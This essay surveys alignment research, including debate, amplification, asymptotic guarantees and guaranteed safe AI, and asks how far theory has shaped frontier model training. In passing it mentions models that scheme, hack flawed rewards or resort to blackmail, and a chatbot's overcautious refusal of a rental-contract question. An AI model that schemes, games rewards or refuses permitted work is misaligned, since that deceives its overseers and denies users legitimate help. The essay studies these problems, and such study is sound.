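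In that interview, Amodei left open whether alignment methods that worked on current models would work on more powerful ones. He sounded more confident in January 2026, when he reported in *The Adolescence of Technology* that training at the level of a model's character and identity was proving powerful and generalised well. His goal for that year, quoted in Lockwood's notes on the essay, was a Claude that "almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution".

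The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's experiments, in which training on advice about ethical dilemmas and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour in tests that looked nothing like the training. Irving's counterexample is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. Its developers had trained it to answer factual questions without being racist, but when they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

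Irving's interviewer pointed out that a more capable model would probably not make Sparrow's mistake. Irving answered that Claude Fable had recently mistaken a question about his rental contract for a cyberattack. That is weak evidence, since the refusal could have come from an overcautious misuse filter. But Anthropic's results don't settle the question either, because anyone can see that blackmail is wrong, and Irving is worried about behaviour that people can't evaluate.

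Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of the misbehaviour of current models to poor grading of tasks that are hard to check, and finds that character training has not fixed this in practice. If that diagnosis is right, developers need better rewards as well as better character training, and debate and amplification were meant to provide those rewards.

### The case for experiments

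Many safety researchers outside the companies also favour experiments. Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2022 that she expected the vast majority of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover to be empirical. Of the theoretical work, she was most interested in that of the Alignment Research Center, which she disclosed her husband had founded. She argued that early work on methods such as AI critics could be valuable even if it looked dull, because companies would build up the tools and know-how to use those methods well later. Others in the discussion disagreed strongly, and one replied that such experiments had so far made models more capable but had done almost nothing for alignment.

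Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly a safety researcher at OpenAI, reached a conclusion similar to Cotra's in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), but was less comfortable with it. He considered repeated experimentation "much more promising" than most abstract theory because science usually works that way. He also thought it embarrassing that the field's best plan was to extend RLHF as far as possible and then ask AI for help.

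### What a better reward is for

Rohin Shah, who leads safety research at Google DeepMind, takes the theorems more seriously than most practitioners do. A post by Stein-Perlman quotes his explanation of how developers could use debate to train a model. Two copies of the model argue about which of its two answers is better, and the developer uses the winning and losing answers as a preference pair, as if a person had compared them. The goal, in Shah's words, is to "provide a reward signal that the AI cannot hack".

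In an online exchange about DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, a critic objected that debate assumes developers can give a debater the goal of finding the truth. Shah disagreed, saying that the rules are meant to make honesty the winning strategy and that theorems show something close to this if the models are capable enough. He acknowledged that these theorems often show only that honesty is one winning strategy, and that reinforcement learning clearly doesn't reach the equilibrium they describe in practice.

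Shah uses the theorems as a reason to expect debate to reward honesty, but doesn't treat them as a guarantee about the trained model. In another post, he rejected the view that DeepMind's approach couldn't scale to powerful AI. His critic was not persuaded, arguing that if the judge is itself an AI, someone has to align it first, and that using the previous model as judge would pass on its flaws. Shah thought this could go either way, because a stronger model might also be better at finding the situations in which its successor would misbehave.

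Shlegeris questioned why a better reward matters in the first place. In a reply to Shah's explanation, he distinguished three dangers of a bad one:

- it could teach a model to scheme, which means pretending to cooperate while pursuing other goals;
- a model could do something catastrophic because the flawed reward favoured it;
- the model could simply be less useful than it would otherwise be.

He considered the last of these the most important reason to work on scalable oversight. He doubted that the second would surprise anyone, because earlier models would first exploit flawed rewards in less harmful ways. Shah agreed that the distinction mattered but was less sure about scheming, and thought bad rewards could make scheming considerably more likely.

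If Shlegeris is right, developers have a commercial reason to adopt debate even without a theorem. Suppose a company's models propose 10,000 code changes a day, and each takes an engineer an hour to check. If debate cut each check to five minutes, the daily work would fall from 10,000 hours to about 830. The company would want to know how many bad changes still got through, which it could measure on a sample. It would have little reason to ask whether the debaters had reached an equilibrium. Debate could therefore enter the training of a released model, which is the third grade of influence, without bringing the fourth any closer.

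### Theory without a promise of proof

Irving and several colleagues left UK AISI in 2026 to found Resolution, a nonprofit that launched as Sequent. Their cofounders came from Timaeus, a group that studies how training data shape a model's behaviour. They plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and automate much of their research. Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof.

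In its launch post, Resolution argues that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. It says companies may find methods that work, but won't have good reasons to be confident in them before they train a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

Among other things, Resolution wants to prove an asymptotic guarantee, which here would mean that the probability of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training time and data. Such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution isn't trying to prove them for neural networks. It will make assumptions about the training process, prove results under those assumptions, and then try to bring practice as close to the assumptions as possible.

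An asymptotic guarantee holds when the number of training examples is "large enough", but it doesn't specify how many that is. If the probability of unsafe behaviour is at most 100/√n after n training examples, getting that bound down to 1% takes 100 million examples. If the constant is a million instead of 100, it takes 10¹⁶. The asymptotic guarantee is true in both cases, and experiments would have to establish which one applies.

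On the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Irving said that theory and practice may connect only loosely even when the research succeeds. Singular learning theory, the mathematics behind Timaeus's work, includes theorems about a learner that updates its beliefs perfectly as data arrive, which is not how anyone trains language models. Timaeus applies ideas from the theorems to language models, using approximations that come with no guarantee, and checks whether the ideas are useful. Irving expects alignment theory to be similar, with "a bunch of judgement calls" at every step and no proofs that a system is safe.

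*Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Edmund Lau's write-up of a talk Irving gave in October 2025, explains what such theory might still achieve. It describes two possible worlds. In "Adversaria", a capable AI will exploit any gap between what its developers asked for and what they meant, so a safety method has to work even in the worst case. In "Basinland", a model that starts out close enough to good behaviour will tend to move closer as training continues, so a method can tolerate errors. Amodei's approach would be reasonable in Basinland but reckless in Adversaria. Irving doesn't claim to know which world we are in. He thinks finding out would be valuable even if the answer were discouraging, because governments could then act on it.

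### Guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers want proofs. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed "provably safe AI" in September 2023 (Goldhaber and Omohundro, *Provably Safe AI*, 2024), and a larger group broadened the idea in May 2024. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues define a family of approaches with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification under that model.

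For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would be a set of equations for how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might require that the daily chance of dangerously low blood sugar stay below one in 100,000. The proof would cover every dose the controller could choose. But if the equations are wrong about patients with a fever, those patients will be in danger even though the proof is valid.

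Unlike a debate theorem, which depends on the judge, the players and the training process, a guaranteed safe system wouldn't depend on how the AI was trained, because the verifier checks the result. The difficulty would be writing an accurate model of the relevant part of the world. That may be feasible for an insulin pump, but for an assistant that answers any question from anyone, the model would have to include how people react to what they read.

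*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists the common objections, including that nobody can build good enough world models or specifications and that AI won't be able to help with the work soon enough. It attributes some objections to misunderstandings and others to uncertainty about what is feasible, and concludes that the approach is still worth pursuing.

Some advocates cite Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that if a system is safe, a formal proof of its safety must exist. But the theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that follow logically from the chosen axioms, and a system could be safe for reasons the axioms leave out.

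Even when a proof exists, it could be far too long to find. Irving objected in 2024 that quantitative limits like this might block the whole approach. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. A proof about an image classifier can't check them one by one, so it has to exploit some regularity in the network, and training doesn't guarantee that a convenient one exists. Irving has worked on formal proof himself and thinks it could do a lot for software security, but he doesn't expect it to contribute much to solving alignment.

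### People and money

The people who devised these proposals have held influential positions at the companies that train frontier models. Amodei, who co-wrote both the debate and amplification papers, became Anthropic's chief executive. Christiano, who also co-wrote both, ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center, according to the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). Irving went from OpenAI to DeepMind. Anca Dragan, who helped invent CIRL, went on to lead AI safety at Google DeepMind, where Shah also works.

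These careers make it implausible that developers haven't heard of the theory. But the same people also brought a rival idea, RLHF, which every major developer adopted. 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) lists the paper by Amodei, Christiano and others that led to it. Debate and amplification had some of the same advocates at the same organizations but didn't become standard, so the advocates' positions can't explain why RLHF did. Cost and how well each method worked with the models of the time are more likely reasons.

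Irving's career suggests limits to how much one person can do. He said in early 2026 that he regretted having "failed to get it started at DeepMind", meaning research on debate of the kind Barnes had done at OpenAI. Little happened for several years. He also said that the more elaborate schemes derived from complexity theory hadn't "cashed out", and that hardly anyone at AI developers had worked on obfuscated arguments. As a co-inventor of debate, Irving has good reason to notice its influence, so the fact that he found little is fairly strong evidence that it has had little, at least at the companies he knows well.

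Governments and philanthropists have started to pay for more theory. UK AISI's Alignment Project has distributed its £30 million across fields such as complexity theory, learning theory and game theory. It aims partly to bring academic ideas into AI companies and test whether they work there. In 2026 Resolution announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

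The grant shows that a major funder considers this research neglected and promising, but it can't be evidence about models that developers had already trained. Resolution's launch post is more informative about those models because it says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. An organisation seeking money has an incentive to describe a gap it could fill, but Resolution's founders would also have benefited from claiming that their earlier theory had changed how companies train models, and they didn't.

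Resolution will spend its money on researchers, AI systems that help with the research, and small and medium-sized experiments. It plans no large training runs. Its founders decided against joining an AI company, partly so that they could raise the alarm publicly if they found only obstacles. If they find a method that works, a developer will still have to choose to use it.
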